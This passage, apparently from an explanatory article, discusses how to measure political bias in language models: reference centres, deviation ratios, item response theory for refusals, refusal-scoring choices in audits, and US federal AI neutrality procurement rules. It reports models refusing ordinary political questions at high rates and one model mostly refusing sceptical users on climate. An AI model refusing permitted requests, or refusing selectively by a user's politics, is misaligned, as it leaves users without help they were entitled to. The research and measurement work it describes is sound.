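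Judged by raw distance, the models matched India best. But India is near the average of all the countries, so a model that ignored the assigned country would match it well too. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore used a different measure:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average ÷ models' distance from the country

On this measure, the United States came first with 1.99 and India came fourth with 1.02. The models' ranking also changed, except for the first three places.

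A model that gave the global average for every country would score exactly 1 on this ratio, and that baseline makes the results look worse than a ranking does. Only five of the 20 countries scored above 1, so for the other fifteen the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers.

Correcting with the ratio can favour countries further from the global average, though. The models can miss one country by 10 points and another by 5, yet have a higher ratio for the first because it is further from the average. The best-matched country therefore depends on whether the researcher measures how close the answers are or how much they improve on a guess.

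### Measuring stance apart from refusal

Neither kind of reference settles how to score a model that won't answer. Counting a refusal as zero makes the model look centrist. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, offers a way to distinguish refusals from centrist answers. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied it to GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a left-wing and a right-wing copy of each, then collected 105 free-text replies from every model to each of 105 statements about American economic and social issues. Another language model sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

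The first stage of the analysis estimates the probability that a model refuses a statement:

probability of refusal = *e*^(*a*(θ − *b*)) ÷ (1 + *e*^(*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, *b* is the value of θ at which a model refuses this statement half the time, and *a* is how sharply the statement separates models that refuse from models that answer. If *a* is 1 and θ is 2 above *b*, the probability of refusal is 0.88.

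The second stage estimates a separate θ for political stance from the answered statements only. The spacing between the four answers can differ from statement to statement, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can count for more on one statement than on another.

The original GPT-3.5 refused to answer 92.55 percent of the time and the original Llama 55.02 percent, while the politically trained copies refused between 0.42 and 12.56 percent. When the original models did answer, they fell between their left-wing and right-wing copies. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are far less biased than earlier studies claimed.

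The refusal rates show that GPT-3.5 usually avoided taking sides on these statements when it was free to do so. The evidence that its stance is balanced is much weaker, because it rests on about 820 of some 11,000 replies, and the statements a model is willing to answer may not be typical. A model that falls between two politically trained copies isn't necessarily at the centre either. It could be clearly left-wing by the standards of American voters and still be to the right of a copy trained to be more left-wing. The researchers acknowledge that their scale is relative to the copies they trained.

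How an audit handles refusals can change its results considerably. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far assistants adjust their stance to the user's political identity. Its main analysis treats refusals as missing, while an alternative scores each one as 5, the midpoint of the stance scale. On abortion, scoring refusals as 5 reduced DeepSeek's measured adjustment from 1.53 to 0.36 and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.02, but GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.70.

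On climate change, scoring refusals at the midpoint had the opposite effect on Gemma, raising its adjustment from 0.20 to 0.69, because Gemma mostly refused sceptical users. According to the audit, developers use the midpoint because they reason that a user who reads both sides takes away a middle position. A reply that declines to discuss abortion gives the user no position, though the reasoning may be fair for a balanced essay.

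Leaving refusals out also has a drawback, because it discards data. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) excluded a prompt from its stance scores only after six failed attempts to get an answer. This loses less data than giving up after one attempt, but the recorded answer may come from a model that would usually have refused.

### Four candidate zero points

| Zero point | What a score of zero means | What moves the zero |
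|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire origin | The answers cancel under the scoring rule | The statements and their weights |
| National average | The answers match a country's average | The country, the year and the questions |
| Midpoint between parties | The model is equally far from both sides | Which parties count, and how much |
| Equal treatment of opposed requests | Both sides get the same help | Which requests count as opposites |

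The questionnaire's origin is the easiest centre to use, but it is also the hardest to defend because no group of people defines it. National averages and party positions both refer to real politics, but they can give different centres. On the 43-model study's scale from strong Democrats (0) to strong Republicans (1), Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of 0.34 is slightly to the right of the median voter's 0.30 but clearly to the left of the midpoint between the partisans, 0.50. The same answers could therefore be described as centre-right or centre-left, depending on which centre is used.

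In a country with many parties, the midpoint also depends on how the researcher combines the parties' positions. If three parties stand at 2, 4 and 9 on a ten-point scale, their average is 5, the middle party is at 4, and the point halfway between the outer two is 5.5. Weighting the parties by votes would give another centre, which would change at the next election.

Equal treatment has the most natural zero. If a model gives two opposed requests the same help, the difference in help is zero, and swapping the two sides doesn't change that. Developers' paired-prompt tests use this idea. However, the measure describes how a model treats its users, not where its opinions lie. A model could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still choose "support" in every survey question about it.

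Someone also has to decide which requests form a fair pair. A request for an essay supporting higher taxes and one for an essay supporting lower taxes are an obvious match. A request to explain why vaccines are safe and one to explain why they cause autism are also opposed, but a model that helped equally with both would misinform one of the users.

### Neutrality in US federal purchasing

Since 2025, the US government has also required the language models it buys to be neutral. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless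 the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

This definition has no zero point, political scale, reference population or maximum score, and it covers what developers intend and disclose as well as what models produce. Vendors can meet the requirement for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The order also calls for guidance that avoids "over-prescription" and lets vendors comply in different ways, so the lack of a fixed test seems deliberate.

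That guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), doesn't add a measurable definition. Agencies must request at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations. The memo gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics, but it sets no pass mark. Such a test is closer to measuring equal treatment than to measuring a model's position on a political compass.

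Agencies have since begun to apply the principles. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) repeats that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Defense Department sent its acquisition leaders a memo on the subject in October. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) quotes a draft contract clause in which the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, describes neutrality in nearly the same way as the order. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that revised contract language takes effect on 19 October.

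A Political Compass score, whether near (0, 0) or at −3, therefore can't by itself establish whether a vendor has complied with the order or the memo.

### What would justify a centre

A researcher who calls a model left or right of centre has to say whose centre they mean, such as that of American adults in 2026. People from that population and the models should answer the same questions with the same options, and the statements should include both left-leaning and right-leaning wording. The study should count refusals separately and report the result both with refusals excluded and with them scored at the midpoint.

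The researcher should then try other reasonable centres. GPT-4o matched strong Democrats or was to their left on every issue, so it is left of both the median voter and the midpoint between the parties, and the choice between these centres doesn't matter. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is left of centre depends on which one is used, so calling it "left of centre" is too vague without naming the reference point.

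It takes more evidence to show that a model is at the centre than to show that it is away from it, because a model can also average near zero by guessing, refusing to answer or holding strong opinions that cancel out. Researchers would have to show that the model's answers change when a statement's meaning is reversed, and that they are close to the chosen centre on each issue as well as overall. They would also need to define "close" before the test, for instance as within 0.1 of the median voter on the scale from strong Democrats to strong Republicans. Without such a margin, they could miss a lean because their study was small or noisy, and report the model as neutral.
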